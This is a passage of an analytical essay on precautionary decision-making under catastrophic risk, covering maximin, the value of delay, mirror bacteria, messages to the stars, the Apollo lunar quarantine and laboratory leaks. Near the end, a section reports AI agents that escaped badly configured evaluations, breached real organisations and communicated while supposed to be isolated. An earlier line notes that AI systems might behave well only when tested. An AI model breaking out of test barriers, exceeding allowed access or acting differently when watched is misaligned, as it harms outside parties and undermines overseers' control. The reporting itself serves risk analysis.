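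His other principle is to take special precautions against the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic. One reason is that people tend not to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and another is that they may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. But he accepts that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves, so a government following either principle still has to examine the alternatives.

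### Forbidding everything or deciding nothing

Critics including Sunstein and the philosopher Neil Manson argue that precautionary principles strong enough to restrict a technology contradict themselves. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives the example of spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which might make a climate catastrophe less likely but might also cause an unforeseen disaster. A rule against any action that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both spraying and not spraying.

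Weaker principles avoid the contradiction but may not settle anything. Stefánsson thinks the Rio wording is close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before a government took cost-effective measures against serious damage. Still, people sometimes demand proof before they will consider any precaution, and the Rio principle is a good answer to them. But it can't settle a dispute between people who already agree that proof is unnecessary.

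According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik proposes a middle way, in which people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with something known, even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. Measures are reasonable if they are effective, proportionate to the threat and worth their cost. Requiring plausibility removes many contradictions, because it excludes disasters for which nobody can suggest a mechanism. But most of the difficult decisions then depend on what counts as reasonable.

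### Preparing for the worst case

Another reply is to use a strict rule, maximin, but only in special circumstances. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, which is usually too cautious.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only if four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable results, and the threats are realistic. He compares this to buying insurance. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, so unlike a ban on every risky action, it doesn't forbid them all. However, if every option could end in human extinction, maximin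 can't rank them.

People also disagree about which rule is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and someone proposes adding iron acetate. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Scientists have three theories about what will happen:

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
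|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. The minimax regret rule instead compares each result with the best one available under the same theory. Adding the chemical may leave people 5 worse off than necessary, and doing nothing may leave them 7 worse off, so adding it is the better choice under this rule. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary choice, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people give up.

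### Stefánsson's impossibility results

Most defenders of precaution accept that a large enough benefit can justify a slight increase in catastrophic risk. Stefánsson proves that this view is hard to combine with a precautionary rule for choosing policies. Such a rule could ignore small differences in risk or ignore risks below a threshold, but he finds a problem with each option.

Suppose people may ignore differences in the chance of catastrophe of less than 10 in 10,000, but must otherwise choose the safer policy. The chance of catastrophe is 10 in 10,000 under policy A, 16 in 10,000 under policy B, and 22 in 10,000 under policy C. B brings enough extra benefit to be at least as good as A, and C brings enough further benefit to be at least as good as B. By transitivity, C should then be at least as good as A. But C is 12 in 10,000 more dangerous than A, so the rule requires people to prefer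 A, which violates transitivity.

A threshold avoids this contradiction, but a policy can exceed it even when each part of the policy falls below it. Suppose a risk of up to 10 in 10,000 is acceptable, and a regulator considers ten chemicals that each carry a separate 2 in 10,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. She can approve every one of them, although together they carry a risk of almost 20 in 10,000, even if they don't interact. To apply the rule consistently, she would have to consider all the chemicals that anyone might ever submit together. The same problem would affect a limit on the risk from each physics experiment, such as the "asteroid test" that laboratory officials discussed, because enough experiments could each pass the test and together be far more dangerous than asteroids.

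The philosopher Martin Peterson proved an earlier version of the result about differences, assuming that ordinary benefits could exactly balance some increase in catastrophic risk. Daniel Steel, who defends the precautionary principle, objected that nobody can find an exact balance with only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence". Stefánsson therefore assumes only that some benefit is large enough to make up for some increase in risk.

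Thomas Boyer-Kassem's more basic objection is that people who believe in precaution may reject such trade-offs altogether. Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to discuss seriously, and points out that many defenders of precaution reject it too. Steel accepts the proof but concludes instead that people who believe in precaution must give up some of the usual principles of rational choice.

The results make it hard to defend a simple precautionary rule for choosing policies whenever people can say which outcome is more likely. They don't apply when people know too little to make that comparison, and they don't affect precautions in how a decision is made, such as requiring a safety review.

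### When a delay is worth its cost

Working out whether to delay requires rough numbers, but it makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *V* of 1 but also causes a loss *L* of 1,000 if the danger is real. If *q* is the chance that the danger is real, the expected value of going ahead is *V* − *qL*, which is positive as long as *q* is below 1 in 1,000. If *q* is 1 in 2,000, the expected value is 0.5, so without more information people should go ahead.

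Now suppose people could wait for a study. Its cost *c* is 0.05, including the benefits they lose while they wait. The study detects a real danger with probability *d* = 0.5 and gives a false alarm with probability *f* = 0.1 if there is no danger. People plan to cancel the project if the study raises an alarm and to go ahead otherwise.

Compared with going ahead at once, the study changes the outcome in two situations. With probability *qd*, it detects a real danger, and people avoid the loss but also give up the benefit, so they gain *L* − *V*. With probability (1 − *q*)*f*, it raises a false alarm and they lose *V*. They pay for the study either way, so the expected gain from delay is:

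*qd*(*L* − *V*) − (1 − *q*)*fV* − *c*

When *q* is 0.0005, this is about:

0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10

The delay is worthwhile. The option value of waiting is about 0.15, the most people should pay for the study.

The answer changes when *q* is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Among ten million projects like this, the danger is real in 1,000, and the study detects it in 500 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 999,900 of the others. Even after an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only about one in 2,000, which is too low to justify cancelling the project. The study therefore can't change the decision, and spending the 0.05 on it would be a waste.

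The same calculation gives these results for other values of *q*:

| Chance that the danger is real | After an alarm | After no alarm | Best choice without a study | Net gain from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 18,000 | Go ahead | −0.05 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 3,600 | Go ahead | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 | Either | 0.35 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 | Cancel | −0.05 |

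With these numbers, the study is worth doing only if *q* is between about 0.0003 and 0.0017. If *q* is higher, people should cancel the project even if the study finds nothing, because the study misses half of all real dangers.

A pause without a study has no such benefit and just loses *c*, unless people learn something in some other way. A study is no better if it is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the danger is real. Then *d* equals *f*, and the gain becomes *d*(*qL* − *V*) − *c*, which is negative whenever people would otherwise go ahead.

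These results depend heavily on *L*. Someone who thinks human extinction is a million times as bad as losing the benefit should cancel the project at any *q* above one in a million. People who disagree about the loss will therefore disagree about delay even if they agree about the evidence. *q* is also a judgement when nobody knows whether the mechanism exists, so the most useful conclusions hold for a wide range of values.

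### Mirror life

The argument for holding back is unusually strong for mirror life, organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in known life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Evolution can't reverse all of these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build a bacterium with all of them reversed.

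In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a bacterium could cause a catastrophe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments the body needs for some immune responses, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually kills them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply.

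Mirror bacteria might also spread in the wild. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so their mirror versions could too. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubt that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could stop the spread, because nobody could deploy either throughout the world's ecosystems.

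The scientists recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would extend this to organisms engineered to survive only in a laboratory, since someone could remove the safeguards comparatively easily. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because these may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

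This proposal satisfies Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Nobody can give a reliable probability, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and scientists can explain each step in the feared chain of causes. Adamala and colleagues also see little benefit in mirror bacteria, because there are other ways to make the useful molecules. They estimate that nobody could build one for at least a decade, so researchers would give up very little by holding back for now.

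Researchers can also study the danger without making mirror bacteria, for instance by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. These tests could show that part of the feared mechanism is weaker than scientists think, but they might never provide enough evidence about a whole living bacterium to end the moratorium. That would be a serious objection to the moratorium if people had much to gain from mirror bacteria.

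The dissent is mostly about how likely the disaster is and where to set limits on research. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Mirror bacteria could also use fewer of the nutrients around them. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but think having few predators might make up for it. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. That makes it harder to dismiss them as opponents of the research, though it doesn't show they are right.

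By 2026 there was wide agreement that mirror life should not be created, but it was unclear how to prevent it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the 2024 call, has said that "pretty much everyone" agrees it is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). The same article adds that prevention is proving difficult. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Scientists are also campaigning to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). According to kz24.news, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem.

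An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint has to become policy, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology existed. One proposal, reported in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Making such rules now, while nobody has built a business or a career on mirror bacteria, would avoid much of the Collingridge dilemma.

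### Messages to the stars

The case for a moratorium is weaker when nobody can say what they would learn by waiting. Some astronomers send radio messages to other stars, which is called messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). In 1974, Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward a star cluster 25,000 light years away. A reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years, but others have since sent messages to much closer stars. A civilisation that received a message might share its knowledge, attack, or do nothing.

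Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, expresses the value of sending a message as:

*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the message, ⟨*M*⟩ is the average value to humanity of the response, and *C* is the cost of sending the message. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative.

Haqq-Misra argues that whether contact with another civilisation would be dangerous is undecidable, meaning that no procedure could reliably answer the question before humans find one. He compares it to the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that takes in all the available evidence and outputs whether contact would be good or bad,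 and a second machine that stops only if the first reaches an answer. This turns the question about contact into a question about whether a machine stops, so he concludes that it is undecidable too.

This proof fails because it goes in the wrong direction. To show that a problem is as hard as the halting problem, one has to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that his question can be rewritten as one about halting, but so can very easy questions. For example, someone could write a program that stops if 17 is prime and otherwise runs for ever.

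His practical argument does not depend on the proof. Perhaps the only way to learn how another civilisation would behave is to find one. In that case, a moratorium justified as time to learn would last until astronomers detect a signal, which may never happen. If every civilisation followed the same policy, there would be fewer signals for anyone to find.

A study can be useful without settling the question if it raises an alarm more often when the danger is real than when it is not, and often enough to justify its cost. Nobody has shown that any study of extraterrestrials could do this. Researchers can still study the transmissions themselves. Baum took part in a risk analysis for the messaging project Lone Signal, which helped pay for his work. The analysis found no significant risk, because the transmitter was no stronger than the radio and television signals already leaking from the Earth.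 That suggests a pause limited to powerful transmissions.

Two of the three policies Haqq-Misra sets out are "precautionary malevolence" and "assumed benevolence". The first assumes that contact would probably be harmful, so people should not send messages until they have found another civilisation by listening. The second assumes that contact would probably be good. Its supporters argue that advanced civilisations could already have noticed the Earth's radio leakage, city lights and atmosphere, and would have done any harm by now. This argument is weaker for distant stars, because the leakage has had at most about a century to reach them.

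Under "preliminary neutrality", people treat the average value of a response as zero, so the only cost of a message is the money. Private groups could send messages, and would stop as soon as anyone discovered another civilisation. This is less neutral than it sounds, because many people would refuse a gamble that was equally likely to save humanity or destroy it, even if its average value were zero. And if the discovery was alarming, nobody could call back the messages already sent.

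### Artificial intelligence

Holding back on artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to justify than holding back on mirror life because people could lose much more. Stefánsson mentions fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses among AI's possible benefits. Gardiner's rule therefore does not clearly apply to AI, since the rule requires people to care little about what they give up.

In March 2023, AI industry leaders signed an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in AI development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that no pause followed. A six-month limit makes a pause easier to accept, but it can run out before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The delay calculation is a reason to ask what researchers would test during a pause and which results would extend it.

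Competition also reduces the benefit of stopping alone. Suppose a developer cancels a project, but its rivals continue and half of the danger remains. In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.0005, detecting a real danger would then save 500 instead of 1,000, and the gain from delay would fall from 0.10 to about −0.03. The pause would still be worthwhile if everyone joined it.

Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors, argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk, even though nobody has proved it. They base this on the precautionary principle combined with governments' duty under human rights law to protect life. They argue that the precautionary principle applies whether scientists agree that an activity is risky, agree that it might be but can't say how likely the harm is, or disagree about whether there is any threat at all. Druzin and colleagues put human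 extinction by AI in the last group.

Some people think the danger is too speculative to regulate. When California considered a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill would force developers to write about "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Scientific disagreement is a poor reason to ignore a threat, since every hypothetical catastrophic risk involves some. But it can't be enough to create a legal duty, because scientists also disagreed about polywater, which turned out not to exist. Courts would need a test of plausibility like Resnik's and would have to decide which experts to believe. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Even if they are right about the duty, a government would still have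 to decide whether to halt AI development, slow it down or allow it under supervision.

### The cost of abstaining

Refusing a dangerous technology can also be dangerous. Baum illustrates the dilemma with invented numbers. He asks whether people should launch an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across many subjects, if it had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60 per cent chance of dying out without it. A machine that worked might remove the other threats, such as nuclear war. If it would, launching it would give humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 40 per cent without it.

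The strong precautionary principle is little help here, because both choices threaten extinction. Maximin doesn't favour either choice, since their worst outcomes are the same. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would launch the machine.

But people may also be able to launch it later. Suppose the 60 per cent risk is spread evenly over a century, so that humanity has about a 91 per cent chance of surviving each decade. If ten years of research would reduce the risk from the machine from 50 to 40 per cent, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

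0.91 × 0.60 ≈ 0.55

Waiting ten years is then better than launching at once, which is still better than never launching. The delay is worthwhile only if the research brings the machine's risk below about 45 per cent. If most of the other danger were in the next few years, waiting would be much less attractive.

People can also reduce the other dangers. Baum suggests cutting greenhouse gas emissions and improving the lives of the world's poor, so that humanity is less likely to become desperate enough to take the gamble. In his example, if the risk of extinction without the machine fell from 60 per cent to below 50, it would be safer never to launch it, even if researchers could not make it less dangerous.

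## Testing in contained settings

A pause is more useful if people spend it on a study that could change their decision. For many technologies, the most direct study is a contained test, which is run behind barriers meant to keep any harm from spreading. Alex Zucker's cyclotron experiments on nitrogen were close to ideal because they could not ignite anything. NASA attempted a much harder test in 1969, when it quarantined three astronauts and their Moon rocks in a Houston laboratory to find out whether they had brought back germs that could devastate life on Earth.

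### What a contained test needs

A contained test can only reveal a danger that also appears at small scale. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse in the same way in a cyclotron as in the open air, so Zucker could learn about the atmosphere from a tiny target. A laboratory test couldn't show how a new technology would change the monsoon, because a monsoon can't be reproduced at that scale.

The test also has to resemble real use. A month of trials on healthy young mice may miss a poison that harms old people after ten years. An AI system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

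A test is contained only if its barrier would stop the hazard people fear, should that hazard exist. Engineers can design filters for a familiar bacterium because they know how small it is and how long it survives, but they don't know either of these things about an organism nobody has found.

Finally, a test is useful only if at least one possible result would change what people do. If a government would go ahead whatever happened to the mice, it gains nothing by exposing them.

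A contained test should be safe and should resemble real conditions, but these requirements often conflict. A sealed cabinet makes it safer to infect a mouse, but makes the experiment less like an epidemic in a city. Testers who want to know what an AI agent would do with access to real computers have to either give it that access or build a convincing imitation.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose people run *n* independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of causing harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a harmless run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

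(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the same three that Kent used to correct the lunar limits. The approximation is poor for very few trials, so this table gives exact figures for the shorter runs:

| Trials without harm | Highest chance of harm per trial (95 per cent bound) |
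|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Establishing an upper bound of one in a million on the risk of disaster per use requires three million harmless trials, and even that may not be enough. If the risk were that high and people then used the technology a million times, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

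The rule also holds only if testers would notice the harm. If they would notice it only one time in ten, they need ten times as many trials to get the same bound. Trials that share a design, a batch of material or a location may all turn out alike, so a thousand of them could provide little more evidence than one.

Nuclear explosions show how slowly repetition builds confidence. Baum counts 2,054 test explosions since the three explosions of 1945. If our only evidence were that none of these 2,057 bombs had ignited the atmosphere, we could say only that the chance per explosion was probably below about one in 700, which would not be reassuring. Physicists are far more confident that a bomb won't ignite the atmosphere because they studied the mechanism by which it could happen.

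### Testing the steps separately

Testing each link in the feared chain of causes can require far fewer trials. Suppose a disaster needs three things to happen in turn, and researchers want to show that its overall chance is below one in a million. They could try the whole process three million times. Or they could show that each step has less than a 1 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, since:

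0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

To be 95 per cent confident that all three limits hold at once, testers need to set each limit slightly above 3/*n*. About 410 harmless trials of each step, or 1,230 in all, are enough.

This saving is possible only if researchers can set up the later steps artificially. For example, they might have to put a microbe into an animal to learn whether it would multiply there, rather than wait for one to arrive by accident. They also need to have identified every route to the disaster, because even excellent limits on three routes do not limit the risk from a fourth that nobody has thought of.

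Another advantage of testing the mechanism is that researchers can often apply the result beyond the conditions they tested. Zucker's measurement, for example, applied to bombs of any size.

### The fear of lunar microbes

The Apollo quarantine began with a warning that most scientists did not take seriously. In 1960 the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences said life was theoretically possible on other worlds and advised precautions with anything brought back from the Moon. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan, then little known, warned that astronauts might return with organisms that could destroy life on Earth. Sagan thought the chance was extremely slim, but he argued that microbes might "multiply explosively" once they reached the Earth, so it would be irresponsible to take any risk (Carter 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*).

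Sagan was thinking of the European explorers who had carried measles and smallpox to people with no immunity, causing millions of deaths. In July 1964, a conference of federal agencies added a second possibility, that lunar organisms might outgrow earthly ones the way crabgrass takes over a lawn.

NASA paid little attention to lunar germs until other parts of the government got involved. A senator asked about them at a budget hearing in 1963. The Public Health Service then threatened to keep the astronauts out of the country unless NASA changed its plans. According to Carter, no politician wanted to publicly accept even a remote risk of killing everyone. Price would recommend much the same reaction.

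The plans for the laboratory grew accordingly. In February 1964, NASA engineers proposed a clean room ten feet square for unpacking the lunar rocks. By October 1965, they were planning an 86,000-square-foot building that would cost $9.1 million, plus $7 million for special equipment.

Its two purposes conflicted. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside than outside, so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean. Biologists wanted lower pressure, so that air would flow in and keep any germs from getting out, and their choice was adopted.

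Some people at NASA thought the entire exercise was unnecessary. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, describes a meeting in September 1965 at which King, of NASA's Houston centre, argued that the Moon's surface was already sterile because it had no air or water and was exposed to intense ultraviolet light, particles from the Sun, and extremes of heat and cold. This was a good argument about the mechanism, but it applied only to the surface, and the health officials weren't satisfied.

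### Moon dust, mice and oysters

Apollo 11 returned in July 1969 with 22 kilograms of lunar material. Scientists ground some of it to dust and baked half of the dust to sterilise it as a control, according to Live Science's *NASA Fed Apollo 11 Moon Rocks to Cockroaches*. If only the unbaked dust made animals ill, the cause was probably alive, but if both kinds did, the dust was probably irritating or poisonous.

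*Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, describes how technicians exposed 35 plant species to material from the first two landings and exposed 15 animal species over four missions. They mixed dust into the food of cockroaches and houseflies, added it to the water of fish and shrimp, and injected it into mice and quail. They also looked for viruses in cell cultures and eggs, and for bacteria at four temperatures and in three gases.

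Researchers who tested lunar material found nothing that could reproduce, apart from microbes they recognised as coming from Earth. Some plants grew better with lunar dust because it supplied nutrients.

Two results might have caused a false alarm. Large numbers of oysters died during the tests for Apollo 11 and Apollo 14, but they died in every group, and the scientists could find no link with lunar material. In the tests for Apollo 12 the oysters stayed healthy. In the second case, an extract from a mixture of two Apollo 11 core samples killed every species of bacterium the scientists tried. They could not reproduce the effect with separate samples taken from other parts of the cores, and never found the cause. Newspapers and magazines noticed the report of this effect.

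The scientists tested 48 samples from six landing sites for living organisms. If each sample counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on the chance of finding detectable life in another would be about 6 per cent. But samples from the same site may be alike. If only the six sites count as independent, the bound rises to 39 per cent. The tests were useful, but people who became confident that the Moon was lifeless relied heavily on what they knew about conditions there.

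### The breaches

NASA's lunar quarantine failed as a barrier. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, Degroot (2023) contrasts the agency's assurances to the public with what happened.

NASA had plenty of warning that its quarantine laboratory could leak. In December 1968 inspectors found 140 deficiencies there. During a rehearsal the following March, containment failed in every room and all the mice died. The committee overseeing the quarantine had based its safeguards on the plague bacterium because it was so deadly, although deadliness has little to do with how easily a microbe gets through a filter. One inspector suggested testing the building with a hardier germ that spreads more readily. NASA refused because an escape could have made its staff ill just before the landing.

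The largest gap in containment was at sea. The original plan was to keep the capsule sealed until it was aboard a ship, but NASA decided that this might suffocate or drown the crew. Instead, the capsule vented on the way down and the astronauts got out in the Pacific. They first put on isolation suits that Navy divers threw into the capsule, but they later found seawater inside the suits, which suggests the suits leaked. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been present, "we would have been toast" (quoted by IFLScience).

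Comparing expected deaths favours keeping the capsule sealed, though NASA's choice to open it is understandable because drowning was a known danger and lunar germs were not. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. Even if sealing the capsule had been certain to kill all three astronauts, opening it would have caused more expected deaths if the chance of a lunar organism killing everybody that way was above about one in 1.2 billion. Nobody had evidence that the chance was that low. NASA had told the public it was taking all precautions when it was weighing one danger against another.

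The breaches inside the laboratory continued for weeks. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that on 25 July a photo technician picked up a film magazine Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand covered in black dust. A glove ruptured on 1 August and sent two technicians into quarantine. Four days later a leaking steriliser exposed four more people. Drains bubbled, and a bag of samples leaked. Soon 19 people were in isolation, including the crew and support staff, and NASA did not tell the public about most of them.

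The medical rules would have made a real emergency worse. An astronaut who became seriously ill could leave quarantine for a hospital, even though serious illness would have been the clearest sign of a lunar disease.

Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Members of the 1964 conference had already thought that no procedure could keep out every organism, and hoped only to hold an infection back until somebody developed a vaccine.

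### Why the quarantine ended

The decision to end the quarantine was more orderly than the quarantine itself. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that in January 1970 the overseeing committee reviewed the results from two missions and what scientists had learned about the Moon, then recommended releasing future crews from quarantine while continuing to test the samples. The Space Science Board agreed in general but kept the quarantine for Apollo 13, which was going to the highlands rather than the plains where the first two crews had landed.

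Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon. NASA quarantined the crew of Apollo 14 because the astronauts planned to bring back a deep core, which might differ from surface soil. When those samples also proved harmless, NASA ended the quarantine requirement in April 1971.

The officials asked before each mission whether it would sample something new. This was better than counting harmless missions, because three harmless missions would only have shown that the chance of harm per mission was below about 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

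### Samples from Mars

Mars is a more plausible home for microbes than the Moon, and China plans to bring back samples from it. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch around 2028 and return around 2031 with about 500 grams of material, according to *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028* (2026). The American programme has stalled. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, citing the Planetary Society, reports that the budget Congress approved in January 2026 effectively closed the programme's office and left about thirty sealed tubes of Martian material with no return date.

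In August, Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) reported that engineers would build a laboratory in Hefei to sterilise, open and process the Mars samples and assess their biological risk. Like the Houston laboratory, it has to prevent the samples and the Earth from contaminating each other. An official said China would follow the policies of the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body.

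The argument that reassured people about the Moon's surface is weaker for the Tianwen-3 samples. Global Times' *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (2026) explains that the mission will drill about two metres down because radiation and oxidation do less damage there. The scientists are mainly looking for traces of ancient life, but living things would also be better protected at that depth.

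In another natural experiment, impacts have thrown pieces of Mars into space, and some have fallen to Earth without any known harm. This evidence resembles the cosmic ray argument for colliders and has a similar gap. Most of these meteorites spent a very long time in space after a violent launch, while a spacecraft will protect its samples and bring them home in months.

Engineers now have better equipment than NASA had in 1969. In Scientific American, Andy Spry envisions a building with biosafety level 4 capability, the standard for the most dangerous known diseases, such as Ebola. To keep the samples clean as well, designers plan what a NASA contractor called "containment inside of containment" in National Geographic.

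*Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (Cowing, 2026) describes a proposal to put the laboratory on the Moon. According to McGill University, supporters argue that no facility on Earth can guarantee to contain an unknown organism after an accident. That is true, but a lunar laboratory would be hard to repair, and returning staff could carry the organism to Earth. A robotic laboratory would avoid the risk from returning staff, but it could do fewer tests.

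### Leaks as a cost of testing

No barrier is perfect, so any decision about whether to run a test should account for the chance of a leak. In the earlier example of a delay, the technology was worth 1, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and the danger had a one in 2,000 chance of being real. A study that detected half of all real dangers produced a net gain of 0.10.

Suppose now that the study is itself a contained test and that, if the danger is real, there is a chance *e* of a leak that causes the full disaster. People would otherwise have gone ahead, so a leak makes things worse only in the cases where the test would have led them to cancel. The extra expected loss is:

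0.0005 × 0.5 × *e* × 1,000 = 0.25*e*

The test remains worthwhile until *e* reaches about 40 per cent. Even a poorly contained test may be better than using the technology everywhere.

But if people would otherwise leave the technology alone, every leak exposes them to a disaster they would not have faced, and the expected loss is 0.5*e*. NASA's choice was of the first kind, because it was going to the Moon anyway. Research that creates a dangerous virus in order to study it is often closer to the second.

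That research has produced the best-known dispute about leaks. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses both virulent and transmissible. From American records of accidents with dangerous pathogens, they took the chance of a laboratory infection as 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying gives:

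0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

This is roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory for each year of the work. Ten laboratories working for ten years would together have about a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the disputed experiments, replied in 2015 that average figures did not apply to his laboratory. It had extra barriers and vaccinated staff, and none of the infections in the American records involved a virus. He estimated that, with his precautions, an accident of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

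The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier was right that a specially built laboratory may be much safer than the average one. But his figure is accurate only if the precautions work as he assumed and fail independently of one another. The chance that one of those assumptions is wrong must be far greater than one in 33 billion, so Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies here. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also uncertain, because it is based on very few accidents.

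Past escapes make extremely low estimates of the chance of an escape hard to believe. In 1978 a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, died of the disease. In 2003 and 2004 workers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and in Beijing the infection spread to people outside the laboratory. None of these accidents caused a pandemic, but they happened in places where everyone knew the germ was dangerous.

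### AI agents that left their tests

The barrier problem takes an unusual form in artificial intelligence testing, because the system being tested may be able to look for a way out. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency, described how the company's AI models reached the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations.

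In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

These incidents are evidence about whether AI agents can get past the barriers their developers actually use, which is one step in the feared chain of events. They are not evidence that a machine could permanently escape human control or cause an existential catastrophe. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The incidents also show that a failed barrier can harm outside organisations that had not agreed to take part, even while the larger risk is unproven.

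The results led OpenAI to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). A better test would have used imitation targets and produced the same warning. Imitations are safer, but they have to be convincing, and they become harder to build as AI systems improve.

### What nobody can contain

A contained test would not reveal the dangers of stratospheric geoengineering because they do not appear at small scale. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test it without fully deploying it.

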